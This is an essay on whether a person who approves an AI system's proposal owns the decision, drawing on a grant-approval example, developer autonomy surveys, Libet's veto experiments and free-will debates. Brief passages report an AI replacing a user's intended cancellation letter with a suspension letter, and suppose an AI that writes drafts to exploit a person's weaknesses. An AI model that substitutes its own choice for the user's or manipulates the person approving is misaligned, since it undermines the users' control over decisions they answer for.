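# Whether approving AI-generated proposals makes a decision one's own

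## What is the question when a person approves an AI's proposal?

AI systems now draft many decisions that people once worked out for themselves, such as which applicants to interview, which software fix to ship, or how to answer a difficult letter. The system produces a proposal, meaning a complete course of action, which takes effect only if a person approves it. Organisations usually record the person who approved as the person who decided. People dispute whether that record is right, because the person may have added nothing to the decision beyond approving it.

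Ana is a trustee of a small charitable foundation. An AI system sends her a draft grant of $80,000 to a clinic, with reasons and a covering letter. She can accept or reject the draft, and if she rejects it, the foundation repeats last year's grant of $20,000. She cannot change the sum to $50,000 or send the money to a school. So she has a veto, which lets her stop a proposal but not replace it. She lacks an amendment right, which would let her change the proposal or put forward another. Ana reads the draft, finds it convincing and approves it. The question is whether the grant is her own decision.

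### Who does which part of a decision

A decision like this has at least six stages: setting the task (for instance, finding a health grant that fits this year's budget), generating options, evaluating them, choosing one, carrying out the choice and reviewing how it went. Ana made the choice, and did some of the evaluating if she read the proposal carefully. The AI generated the option. It also did a good deal of evaluating before Ana saw anything, since it could have drafted a hundred other grants and sent her only this one.

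Decades ago, economists and engineers also separated generating options from choosing among them, so that different parties could do each. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divided an organisation's decisions into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to implement), implementation and monitoring. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment on automated control, divided the work shared by an operator and a computer into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it.

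How much the AI takes over depends on the arrangement. Four are common, and Ana's foundation could adopt any of them.

| Arrangement | Generating options | Evaluating | Choosing | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal to accept or reject | AI | AI, then Ana | Ana, between the draft and last year's $20,000 | Only after Ana approves |
| A menu | AI | AI cuts the list, Ana compares the rest | Ana, within the list | Only after Ana chooses |
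| An editable draft | AI first, Ana if she wishes | AI, then Ana | Ana | Only after Ana approves |
| Action unless vetoed | AI | AI, and Ana if she looks in time | AI | AI, unless Ana stops it |

The limits of a menu are easy to miss because it seems to offer plenty of choice. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes these limits in hiring. When an AI ranking decides who reaches the interview stage, the managers who pick from the shortlist exercise real judgement, but they have no way to choose the applicants below the cut. Similarly, if the AI offers Ana three clinics, her comparison will not include the school, however careful it is.

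An editable draft lets Ana amend the proposal and so help generate the options, though she may not do so. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for people who offer mental health support online, two participants described their work as proofreading or cleaning up when the AI had written most of the reply. Users retained more authorship when they supplied the intent behind the message and kept authority over how to express it.

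Under the last arrangement, the AI makes the choice, and the money goes out even if Ana is on holiday. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a still smaller role for the person at the far end of its scale, as an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency stop.

People still tend to set the task even when AI does much of the drafting. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team with ties to Fudan University built an AI model with the help of AI agents. The team used participants' task records to identify who proposed and who selected each option. An AI proposed and a person selected in 55.4% of decisions about methods, compared with 16.9% of decisions about goals or scope. People made the final choice in 85.5% of method decisions and 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. The kind of decision therefore affected who proposed the options far more than who chose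 among them. The team still worried that researchers might become reviewers who can only say "yes".

### Four things "her own decision" can mean

A decision is attributable to Ana if it expresses her own values or will. It originated with her if the decision, or the option chosen, came from her. She is answerable for it if others can properly ask her for reasons. She has felt ownership of it if she feels that it is hers. These usually go together, which is why people use one phrase for all of them. But in slightly different versions of Ana's case, some hold without the others.

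Suppose Ana approves forty grant drafts late at night without opening them. This is rubber-stamping, approval without a judgement that could have led to rejection. One of the drafts, which was the AI's idea, funds a clinic, although Ana thinks the foundation should fund schools instead. By morning she has forgotten it. The board can still ask her why she approved the grant, and she owes them an answer, but the grant is hers only in that sense. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) finds a milder form of this split in academic peer review, where AI involvement can leave people responsible for a judgement without owning it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) adds that people who use AI tend to take the full blame for bad results but share the credit for good ones with the system.

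Now suppose that the founders let a trustee release one grant a year without explaining it to anyone. Ana uses it for the AI's clinic proposal because she has cared all her life about treatment for people who cannot pay. The grant is attributable to her, since the choice expresses her values about as fully as a choice can. But it is hers in no other way, because she did not think of it, nobody is entitled to her reasons, and the standard form on the screen makes approving it feel like dealing with office mail.

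A person can approve an AI's proposal even when it differs from what they set out to do. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), participants set out to send a cancellation letter, but an AI replaced it with a suspension letter, and 45 of 60 people sent the replacement. The researchers measured final intent only after the letters had been sent, so nobody knows how many people noticed the swap.

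Origination can also occur on its own. Five years ago Ana wrote a memo proposing $80,000 for the clinic. She has since changed her mind, forgotten the memo and left the board. The AI finds the memo in the files and uses it to draft the grant, and her successor approves it. The option came from Ana, but it no longer expresses her values, she has no duty to defend it, and she feels nothing when she hears about it.

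A person can have felt ownership of a decision without any other kind of ownership. This would happen if Ana practised on a training copy of the software that wasn't connected to the bank, picked the letterhead, pressed the button and went home proud of her grant. A colleague had approved the real grant that morning, and a clause that Ana skipped ties the money to a programme she opposes.

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Respondents disowned work that they had merely approved. One said, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Only 42% said that they could definitely have done the task that felt like their own without AI, against 63% for the other task, so the feeling of ownership seems to depend more on leading the work than on being able to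 do it. The sample was small (52 complete responses) and came largely from the researchers' own networks, which leaned towards heavy users of AI. What people claim in public may also differ from what they feel. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) cites earlier research in which users often did not think they had authored AI-generated text but did not publicly declare AI authorship either.

### Two rival answers

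Some disputes about approval end once the parties notice that one means "answerable" and the other means "attributable". A real disagreement remains about what Ana must contribute for the decision to be her own.

Authorship views hold that she must have shaped the content of the decision. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, argues this using the example of a recruiter who reviews an AI-ranked shortlist. She can override the ranking at any point, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off. Walton calls this being "attributable", in a thinner sense than the one above, meaning that an observer can trace the outcome to somebody. But the system ranked applicants by how well they matched a definition of "high performer" drawn from old hiring records that the recruiter never examined. The decision depended on a hard question, what should count as merit, which was settled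 before she received the list. She never judged that question, even though she had full control of the system.

The same holds for Ana. The AI ranked $80,000 for the clinic first by some standard, perhaps the number of patients treated per dollar. If she never asked whether the foundation should judge grants by that standard, she accepted an answer to a question she had not considered. On this view, that is so even if the grant is excellent. Better AI makes the problem worse, because a good track record makes deference reasonable and checking feel pointless.

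Walton allows Ana to leave the drafting to an AI but requires her judgement at five points: the ends the system serves, the standards its output must meet, the checking of that output, the decision to act on it, and the final form that someone answers for. The paper is itself a test case, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped to draft it. Walton claims responsibility for the result on the grounds of having originated the thesis, set the standards and verified every claim.

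On the ratification view, informed acceptance is enough to make a decision one's own. To ratify is to adopt as one's own an act or draft that someone or something else produced. Long before AI, trustees voted on grants that staff had proposed, and the grants were the board's. Fama and Jensen describe the same division between proposing and ratifying in large corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits. They explain that it lasts because people who initiate spending without bearing much of its cost need a check, so organisations give ratification and monitoring to someone else. A trustee who drafted every grant herself would weaken that check. The same view applies outside organisations. A patient who agrees to an operation did not invent it, and people could call very few choices their own if they had to come up with the options themselves.

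Much depends on what "informed" means here. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) requires the person who authorises an action to have access to the relevant uncertainty and an effective opportunity to alter, limit or refuse that action. Ana can refuse the proposal but cannot alter or limit it, and it is not obvious that being able to refuse is enough.

The argument from organisations also has a gap. Fama and Jensen explain why splitting proposal from ratification keeps costs and abuses down, which is a good reason to hold the ratifier answerable but doesn't settle whether the decision expresses her values. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, are more useful on that question. They take autonomy to need competence, the mental capacities for practical reasoning, and authenticity, which means that the values behind a choice are truly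 the person's own. Neither condition requires her to think up the options, which favours ratification. But Buijsman and his colleagues also argue that repeated use of AI support can shift people's values without their noticing. If that has happened to Ana, she is judging the proposal by standards she partly absorbed from the system that wrote it.

Neither camp would say that Ana made the forty unread grants fully her own, and both would say that a grant was hers if she had rethought and rewritten it from top to bottom. They disagree about the original case, in which Ana understands the draft and agrees with it but did not set its standards and would not have thought of it herself.

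### What software developers already accept

Many people work as though the ratification view were correct. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The answers of 448 developers yielded 1,535 responses about particular tasks. The researchers placed each response on a five-level scale, according to the most autonomy the developer would accept:

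1. AI has no role.
2. AI suggests, and the developer decides and produces the work.
3. AI may produce the work, but it takes effect only after the developer signs off.
4. AI decides and acts, and the developer may veto.
5. AI decides and acts on its own.

Three language models did the sorting by majority vote, and two researchers who recoded a sample by hand agreed closely with them.

The median was level 3, which is Ana's arrangement. In at least half of the responses, developers accepted work that an AI had produced. In only 26% did they let the AI proceed without required approval, with 10% keeping an optional veto and 16% accepting full automation. The other 74% include responses from developers who wanted only suggestions or no AI at all. For design work and human-facing work such as mentoring, the median was level 2.

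At level 3 the scale lists the developer as the one who decides, so it already treats ratifying a proposal as deciding. The survey can therefore show how widely people rely on that view, but not whether they are right to. The responses are also stated preferences from one company that is keen on AI. A developer who insists on signing off may still exercise little judgement when doing so, since people often adopt an AI's recommendation even when it is wrong.

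The developers' reasons fit the ratification view less well than their preferences do. When developers felt one standard deviation more accountable for a task, the odds that they would let AI produce the work at all were about 18% lower, even though a sign-off would still have been required. Identifying with a task made no clear difference to that choice, but it was associated with 22% lower odds of letting the sign-off become optional. Heavier demands were associated with 20% higher odds of letting it become optional. One developer, speaking of code review, said that "marking my approval puts my name on it". For this developer, approval was enough to create responsibility, and they would accept only suggestions from AI in the task.

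## Is the power to veto enough for agency?

Ana can stop the grant to the clinic, although the idea for it wasn't hers. Benjamin Libet, a physiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, argued that people have much the same kind of control over their own movements. He thought that unconscious brain activity starts a voluntary act, and that the conscious person can only let it go ahead or stop it. If ordinary actions work this way and are still people's own, it seems much less strange that a decision could be Ana's own when she only approved it. Whether the comparison holds depends on what Libet's experiments showed and on how similar flicking a wrist, the task in those experiments, is to giving away $80,000.

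### What Libet measured

In 1965 Kornhuber and Deecke found that a slow electrical change, called the readiness potential, begins in the brain up to a second or more before people move at a time they choose. Scalp electrodes can detect it only if researchers average the recordings of many movements. Libet wanted to know whether people become aware of wanting to move before this change begins, as one would expect if the conscious wish starts the process.

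He and his colleagues published their answer in 1983. As Libet, in *Do We Have Free Will?*, describes it, each trial had four steps:

1. The participant watched a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds, like a very fast clock hand.
2. The participant flicked a wrist or the fingers whenever the urge came, without planning the moment.
3. Electrodes recorded the readiness potential and the instant at which the muscle became active.
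4. Afterwards the participant reported where the spot had been when they first noticed the wish to move.

Nine people took part, and Libet averaged their recordings over series of 40 trials. To check their reports, he also gave them a weak pulse on the hand at random moments and asked when they had felt it. They placed it about 50 milliseconds too early, so he corrected their reported times for the wish to move by that amount.

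| Event | Time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, if the participant had loosely planned when to move | about 1,050 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, if the movement was spontaneous | about 550 ms |
| Participant notices the wish to move, as reported | about 200 ms |
| The same, corrected | about 150 ms |
| Too late to stop the movement, on Libet's estimate | about 50 ms |

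In spontaneous movements, the readiness potential began about 400 milliseconds before the conscious wish to move, and the order was the same in every participant. Libet concluded that the brain starts the act unconsciously. But the wish still came before the movement, leaving about 100 milliseconds in which a person might intervene.

### From free will to "free won't"

In 1985, and again in 1999, Libet proposed that people can use this interval to veto the act, an idea others have called "free won't". On this view, urges arise from unconscious processes, and the conscious person selects which of them may become actions. Libet wrote that one could "accept or reject the program offered up by" those processes, which also describes Ana's screen quite well. He concluded that nobody should blame people for an urge alone, since they cannot control which urges they have, but that it is fair to hold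 them responsible for acting on one, since they can control whether they do.

Libet's evidence for the veto was thinner than his evidence about timing. Participants said they sometimes felt an urge to move and suppressed it, but the muscle signal triggered the recording, so a suppressed urge left no trace. Libet's team instead had people prepare to move at an arranged time and then cancel the movement 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand. A large readiness potential appeared and no movement followed. This shows that people can halt a movement they have prepared, though halting one at an arranged time is easier than catching a sudden urge.

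Brass and Haggard came closer to a free veto in 2007. They scanned people who prepared key presses and chose when to cancel some of them at the last moment. An area in the middle of the upper frontal lobe was more active when people cancelled. In *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition* (2014), Schel, Kühn, Brass, Haggard and colleagues scanned each participant during two tasks. In one, participants chose whether to hold back a response they were strongly inclined to make. In the other, an external signal told them to stop. Trustees can also veto in either way. Ana might reject the grant because she doubts that the clinic can spend the money well, or because a fraud alert appeared beside its name. The second rejection is less her own judgement than the first, even though she presses the same button.

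### Does the veto have unconscious causes too?

If unconscious activity precedes the decision to move, it may also precede the decision not to move. Libet saw this problem, and his earlier work made it worse. He had found that the brain needs about half a second of activity to produce awareness of anything. A conscious veto that took half a second to prepare would have to begin well before the person noticed the urge it was meant to stop.

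One response, which Libet attributes to Max Velmans, is that the veto begins unconsciously but is still the person's own choice. Libet rejected this, arguing that we do not hold people responsible for what they do during an epileptic seizure because they have no conscious control over it, and that the same would apply to an unconscious veto. He proposed that the veto is a control function, which differs from merely becoming aware of something and may not need unconscious preparation. The considerations behind a veto and the awareness of having decided might both develop unconsciously without determining what the person decides. He added that no experiment had shown otherwise.

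Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, tested whether free decisions to hold back depend on earlier brain activity. They analysed brain recordings from 13 of their 14 volunteers. On each of 560 trials, a coloured circle signalled whether to press a key as fast as possible, press it after the shortest possible delay, choose freely between the two, or not press at all. The researchers looked at brain activity just before the circle appeared, when nobody could know which kind of trial was coming. On free trials, a slow wave that builds up while people wait for a signal was larger before quick presses than before delayed ones. There was no such difference on instructed trials. The researchers concluded that free decisions to hold back depend partly on the state the brain happens to be in beforehand.

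The title overstates this result. Participants pressed the key on every free trial, so they sometimes delayed the press briefly but never refused to make it. The researchers also sorted the free trials afterwards by splitting each person's reaction times at the median, so a slow press counted as a decision to delay even if the person had been distracted. They answer that the quick and delayed presses differed by around 600 milliseconds, far more than lapses of attention usually cause. That is a fair reply, but they acknowledge that the sample was small, and activity that makes a choice more likely does not determine it.

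Libet's position has a problem even without this experiment, because he holds starting and stopping an act to different standards. If an unconscious origin prevents an act from being free, it should also prevent a veto from being free. If it doesn't, people don't need the veto to be free. Other researchers accept that people can veto actions but don't give the veto a special status. *Predict or classify* (2016) includes a veto in its model of voluntary movement, but attributes it to particular brain networks and rejects what it calls the dualistic flavour of Libet's view.

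This is mostly good news for Ana. Her judgement that the clinic deserves the money has causes she knows nothing about, but so does every judgement, and that alone can't disqualify it. The exception is the case Buijsman and his colleagues raised, in which one of the hidden causes is the AI whose proposals she is supposed to be checking.

### The point of no return

Libet estimated that people can veto a movement until 50 milliseconds before it begins. He based this on the time the motor cortex needs to activate the nerves in the spine, which does not show how late people can still stop themselves. A group in Berlin tested this limit by having people play against a computer that tried to predict their movements. Schultze-Kraft (2016) gives the full account in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*.

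Twelve people took part, but two had readiness potentials too weak for the computer to use. A light turned green, and after two seconds the participant could press a foot pedal at any time unless the light had turned red. Participants won a trial if they pressed on green and lost it if they pressed on red. In stage I, the red lights came at random. The researchers then trained a program to recognise the brain activity that came before each person's movements. In stages II and III, the program checked the latest 1.2 seconds of activity every 10 milliseconds and turned the light red when it predicted a press. Participants learned about the program only before stage III, when the researchers told them to try to be unpredictable.

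| Outcome, as a share of trials | Stage I (random) | Stage II (predicted) | Stage III (predicted, participants told) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after the red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move but did not press | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Red light and no visible movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Trying to be unpredictable did not clearly change the results or the shape of the readiness potential. The readiness potential began more than a second before movement, yet people hardly ever moved if the light turned red at least 200 milliseconds before their calf muscle became active. If it turned red later, they could not help starting to move, though they could often pull back before they reached the pedal. The researchers called this 200-millisecond mark the point of no return, and described a further one during the movement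 itself.

In the trials with no visible movement, the participant may have cancelled a movement or never intended one. The researchers looked for another sign of preparation, a change in brain rhythms with a different source from the readiness potential. A program trained on this sign classified 58.9% of these trials as preparation for movement, compared with 50.5%, or about chance, for the random red lights in stage I. So at least some of the trials were real cancellations, but the experiment cannot show how many.

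The result refutes the idea that the readiness potential sets off a chain of events that nobody can interrupt. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) therefore presents it as restoring some of the room for autonomy that earlier experiments seemed to take away. But participants stopped in response to a light. Schultze-Kraft notes that most of the 200 milliseconds was probably the time it takes to see a signal and respond to it, since a command takes only 25 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the calf. Someone who changes their mind without a signal might have longer to stop.

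A conscious veto requires time between noticing the wish to move and the point of no return. Libet's participants noticed the wish about 150 milliseconds before moving, on his corrected figure. If the point of no return is 200 milliseconds before movement, they noticed it too late to veto. According to *Probing for Intentions* (2019), Matsuhashi and Hallett used a different method and put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds, which would leave about 20 milliseconds for a conscious veto. These studies used different movements and measurements, so the exact gap is unreliable. Still, the interval on which Libet based human responsibility is either very short or nonexistent.

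The point of no return that the Berlin group studied varies from one movement to the next and may be impossible to detect in a single case. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* therefore warns against using predicted intentions to trigger critical actions, because acting sooner leaves the person less time to reconsider. The same warning would apply to an AI that sent Ana's money as soon as it predicted her approval.

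### Had the brain already decided?

Everything so far has granted Libet that the brain starts the act when the readiness potential begins. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and two colleagues offered another explanation, the stochastic accumulator model. It treats activity in the brain's movement areas as a quantity, *x*, that drifts up and down at random and produces a movement when it crosses a threshold. Over each short step of time, Δt, it changes by

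Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, which reflects the participant's sense that they ought to move at some point. The leak, *k*, pulls *x* back as it rises. The random term ξ changes at every step, and *c* sets its size. Without the random term, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*, below the threshold, and the person would not move. *x* crosses the threshold only after a run of upward fluctuations.

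In the model, the readiness potential is a product of averaging. Researchers align the recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. Every recording they include ends with *x* crossing the threshold, so *x* must have been fairly high just before, and since it changes gradually, it must usually have been climbing for a while. The average therefore shows a smooth rise. Averaging a river's level over the week before each flood would produce the same curve, but the water also rose in plenty of weeks without a flood, and the flood was not yet inevitable on the first day of the rise. Schurger (2018) later refined the model in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, replacing its purely random noise with noise that is correlated over time, as noise in the brain is.

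On this model, the decision to move comes at or near the crossing. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (2018), a review, reports Schurger's estimate of roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of deciding. There would then be no earlier, unconscious decision for the conscious person to approve or veto. That would remove much of the threat to free will, but it would also take away a comfort that Libet seemed to offer Ana, that everyone is already in her position, approving or vetoing decisions already made unconsciously.

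Some researchers think random fluctuation is only part of the explanation. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had people wait for a target on a screen and let them skip the wait, either when they chose or when instructed. Brain activity became more similar across trials before the chosen skips than before the instructed ones, which suggests that a consistent process of preparation precedes a free action. The accumulator model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that the noise falls as the action approaches. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022) reports that activity across the cortex could be used to predict lever pulls three to five seconds ahead. But predicting an action does not show that the animal has already committed to it. Thirst, for example, makes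 a mouse more likely to pull a lever for water, but the mouse may still not pull it. The accumulator model is not established, but it is plausible enough that the readiness potential alone cannot show that an unconscious decision has been made.

### What the participants had already decided

Libet's participants had also consciously decided, long before they sat down in front of the clock, to come to the laboratory and follow the instructions. *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience* (Ota, 2020) sets out the usual argument from the experiments against free will in three premises: conscious will does not start the movements in these experiments, movements that it does not start are not free, and if these movements are not free, neither are everyday actions. Many philosophers attack the first premise by pointing to the participants' prior intention, without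 which no wrist would have moved.

Libet distinguished deliberating about what to do from the final intention "to act now". Participants who had loosely planned when to move still reported the final wish about 200 milliseconds before moving, so he thought the same sequence might hold for all voluntary acts, however long the deliberation. If it does, it covers only the last half-second of a decision whose content the person settled earlier, and it gives no reason to think that the earlier, conscious part did nothing. Even the accumulator model leaves a role for that part, since the steady push towards moving exists only because the participant has agreed to do the task.

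Ana's prior intention does less to make the grant her own decision. Suppose she asked the AI for a health grant that fits this year's budget. The draft carries out that intention, so to that extent the grant began with her. But she had left open who would get the money and how much, whereas Libet's participants had already chosen the movement and left open only when to make it. If the draft arrived without her asking, her only prior intention was to serve as a trustee, which commits her to funding the clinic about as much as agreeing to take part in research commits someone to flicking a wrist.

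### From a wrist to a grant

The urge to move arose in the participant's own brain. Velmans could therefore say that even an unconscious choice was the person's own, because the process behind it was part of the person. The AI is not part of Ana. Two-stage models of free will, in which one process generates options and another selects among them, also usually place both processes in one mind. So if people own the impulses they don't veto partly because those impulses arose in them, this doesn't show that Ana owns the AI proposals she approves.

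Ana does have one advantage here. Ota argues that the experiments show that people are mistaken about their actions, since they feel that they consciously started something that was already under way. Ana need not make this mistake, because she knows that an AI wrote the draft. She can also ask what it might have left out.

Ana has far more time than the participants did. They had perhaps a tenth of a second to stop a movement, which is too short to consider whether moving is a good idea. Ana can take a week to read the clinic's accounts, ring its director and ask the other trustees what they think. She also has something to think about, because a grant can be wise or foolish, whereas it didn't matter when the participants flicked their wrists. Her veto can therefore express her values in a way that theirs could not. The extra time makes no difference, though, if she spends the week on other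 things and approves the draft in two seconds on Friday afternoon.

Ana is also in a better position than Libet's participants because the grant can't go ahead until she approves it. Libet considered whether consciousness might act as a trigger, so that no act could go ahead without it, and found no evidence for this. People carry out habitual movements without noticing any wish to make them. In his account, the movement happens unless the person stops it. Ana's approval is the kind of trigger he looked for, since the clinic doesn't get the $80,000 without it. She would be much closer to his participants if the foundation made grants automatically unless she vetoed them. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* makes a similar distinction between predictive text, where the user must give a further command, and a speech implant that talks until its user stops it.

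Saying no has larger consequences for Ana than for the participants, however. A participant who suppressed an urge to move stayed still until another urge came soon after, so participants had some control over when they moved as well as whether they did. When Ana says no, the foundation repeats last year's $20,000. She may approve a grant she has doubts about because she thinks the alternative is worse, and her approval will look the same as that of a trustee who thinks $80,000 is exactly right.

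Filevich and her colleagues divide a decision to act into three parts: what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. In Libet's experiment, the researchers chose the action and the participants agreed to it, which left them to decide only when and whether to do it. Some later experiments did let people choose what to do. In one that Ota describes, researchers used brain scans to predict, about seven seconds ahead, whether someone would press a button with the left or the right hand. The predictions were 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. But nobody has a reason to prefer one hand to the other in such a task.

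Authorship and ratification views disagree mainly about control over the content of a decision. Both can accept that Ana controls whether the clinic gets $80,000, and that with a week to think it over she owes the board her reasons. A veto is enough for that much agency, and Libet was right to connect it with responsibility. But suppose that after a week of careful reading she concludes that the clinic should get $50,000. Whether she approves or rejects the proposal, the clinic will get an amount she thinks is wrong.

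## Must a person be the source of a decision to own it?

The clinic gets $80,000 only if Ana says yes. A defender of the authorship view can accept that and still object that the AI proposed the grant, so Ana was never its source. Philosophers of free will argue about a similar requirement, called sourcehood, that an agent must be the source of an action in the right way. Many think this matters more than whether the agent could have done something else.

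In *Source Incompatibilism and Its Alternatives*, Timpe (2007) describes a professor named Kelvin who is deciding whether to go jogging or stay in bed and watch television. Kelvin goes jogging, and the only other possibility was that God would strike him dead at that moment. Having this alternative doesn't make Kelvin praiseworthy, because he had no control over which of the two happened. Timpe notes that philosophers usually describe the missing control by saying that the action must originate in the agent.

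Harry Frankfurt argued that people may not need alternatives to be responsible for a decision. In examples like his, someone decides for her own reasons, unaware that a hidden device would have forced the same decision on her if she had been about to decide otherwise. The device never operates, so it seems irrelevant to her responsibility. Suppose a fault in the foundation's software would have paid the clinic even if Ana had pressed "reject". If she read the draft, agreed with it and approved it, the fault had nothing to do with why she approved. On Frankfurt's view, even a working veto may be unnecessary, and owning a decision depends on how it came about.

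### How far back must responsibility go?

Robert Kane is a libertarian about free will, meaning he thinks people have free will but would not if determinism were true and earlier causes made every event inevitable. In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) says free will requires "ultimate responsibility", which means that people must be responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for their action. If Ana's character and motives fully explain why she approved the grant, she is ultimately responsible for approving it only if her earlier choices make her at least partly responsible for having that character and those motives.

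This would require an endless series of earlier choices unless some of them had no sufficient cause or motive. Kane calls these "self-forming actions" and thinks they happen when people are torn. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that this conflict makes the activity in her brain undetermined, with each desire acting as noise that the other must overcome. Whichever she chooses, she acts on purpose and for reasons she endorses at that moment.

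Ana could meet Kane's condition, because he does not require every free act to be self-forming. On his account, people also act of their own free will when they act from a character they helped to form. If Ana came to care about poor patients through a few hard choices in her twenties, she can calmly approve the clinic's grant in half an hour and still be ultimately responsible for it. Kane also doesn't require her to be responsible for the background conditions of her choice, and the arrival of a draft seems to be one of them. But he excludes acts that other agents control, so he could object if the AI had manipulated her.

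Derk Pereboom, a source incompatibilist, holds that people whose actions result from causes beyond their control are not the source of those actions in the way moral responsibility requires. He gives this more weight than their lack of alternatives. Unlike Kane, he doubts that anyone is such a source. Timpe reports that Pereboom thinks fitting this kind of origination into modern physics would take wildly improbable coincidences.

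Pereboom also argues from manipulation. According to an article from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the argument assumes that if one agent manipulates another into a decision, the second agent did not make it freely. Pereboom uses this against philosophers who say that a decision is free if the right kind of causal process produced it, even if that process was fully determined. Some critics answer that interference by another agent disrupts a person's agency in a way that ordinary causes do not. If they are right, an AI that writes its drafts to exploit Ana's weaknesses threatens her agency more than the upbringing that gave her those weaknesses. But giving her an honest draft that she can check is not manipulation.

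Pereboom explains in *Free Will* that the two sides disagree about a narrow kind of responsibility called "basic desert", which means deserving praise or blame just for having done the act, whatever good the praise or blame may do. Incompatibilists can accept that people are answerable for their actions even if determinism is true. So if Ana is not the ultimate source of the grant, she may not deserve praise for it in this basic sense, but the board can still ask her why she made it.

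### Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson thinks that nobody can be the ultimate source of what they do, whether or not determinism is true. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, calls his case the Basic Argument. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. When people act for reasons, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including what they value.
2. To be truly responsible for what they do, they must therefore be truly responsible for how they are, at least in some respects.
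3. To be truly responsible for how they are, they must have consciously chosen to be that way.
4. They could make that choice only in the light of principles they already had, P1.
5. To be responsible for having P1, they must have chosen P1 in the light of still earlier principles, P2, and so on without end.

Ana approves the grant because she believes that poor people should get treatment. Perhaps she adopted that belief deliberately at twenty, after working in a hospital. But she adopted it because she already cared about fairness, and she may have learned that from her parents. Random events in this history wouldn't make her the source of her decision, because she isn't responsible for those either.

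Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean a kind that would at least make it intelligible to punish people in hell or reward them in heaven. He accepts that people can't help believing they have it. If someone about to spend their last ten pounds on a cake meets an Oxfam collector at the shop door, they will feel that what happens next is entirely up to them, even if they accept the argument.

In reply to Kane, Strawson asks why the businesswoman wouldn't merely be lucky to stop and help if the outcome of her struggle is partly undetermined and her existing character shapes the rest. Kane can rightly say that stopping would be no accident, since she was trying to do it. But that doesn't explain why this effort succeeded and the other failed, and she would have to control that to be the ultimate source of her decision. *Libertarian Control and Ultimate Responsibility* (2023) also objects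 that Kane's own model of how character develops leaves people with very limited ultimate responsibility for their characters.

The second step of the Basic Argument is the easiest to doubt. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that common sense partly supports the demand for self-creation and partly contradicts it, so Strawson cannot rely on common sense alone to establish it. But even if the Basic Argument is sound, it applies as much to a grant that Ana thought up and drafted herself as to an AI proposal.

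### A weaker requirement

A weak version of sourcehood requires only that the action come from the agent's own evaluation. Many compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if determinism is true, have proposed something similar. Strawson describes them as considering people responsible unless certain constraints caused the act, such as threats, hypnotic commands, compulsions or desires that feel alien. Many now add that the agent must be able to respond to reasons. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing humanlike AI, applies a similar idea to the authorship of decisions by examining whether alternatives were genuinely available, whether the reasons were the user's own and whether disagreement was possible.

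Anyone who uses sourcehood to argue that approving an AI proposal doesn't make the decision one's own faces a dilemma. On Strawson's version, Ana doesn't own the grant decision, but nobody owns any other decision either. On Kane's version, she may well own it. Anyone who thinks before approving seems to meet the weak version. If Ana reads the draft, compares it with what she cares about and approves it because the clinic meets her standard, her approval comes from her own evaluation.

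An authorship view therefore needs something in between. An obvious candidate is that the option must come from the person's own mind. This would distinguish the AI's draft from the grant Ana thought of in the bath, but it assumes that people originate the ideas that come to them.

### Where do people's own options come from?

Dennett, in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, a chapter published in 1978, asks how someone can be "an author of decisions, and not merely the locus of causal summation" for outside influences. Dennett was a compatibilist, but he offered libertarians a model with room for chance. In its central passage, reproduced in Peped's *Extract 10* (2015), a person facing an important decision has a "consideration-generator" that produces a series of partly undetermined considerations. The person then rejects those that seem irrelevant and reasons from the rest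 to a decision.

Dennett took the idea from the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that "it takes two to invent anything". One makes up combinations, and the other chooses among them, recognising what is important to him. The Information Philosopher's *What If* traces the remark to Jacques Hadamard's book on invention in mathematics, which discusses Henri Poincaré's idea that the unconscious mind combines ideas at random. If a person can be the author of a decision although a partly random process supplied the material, it is hard to see why that process must happen in her own brain, so Valéry's two could be Ana, who chooses, and her AI, which makes up the combinations.

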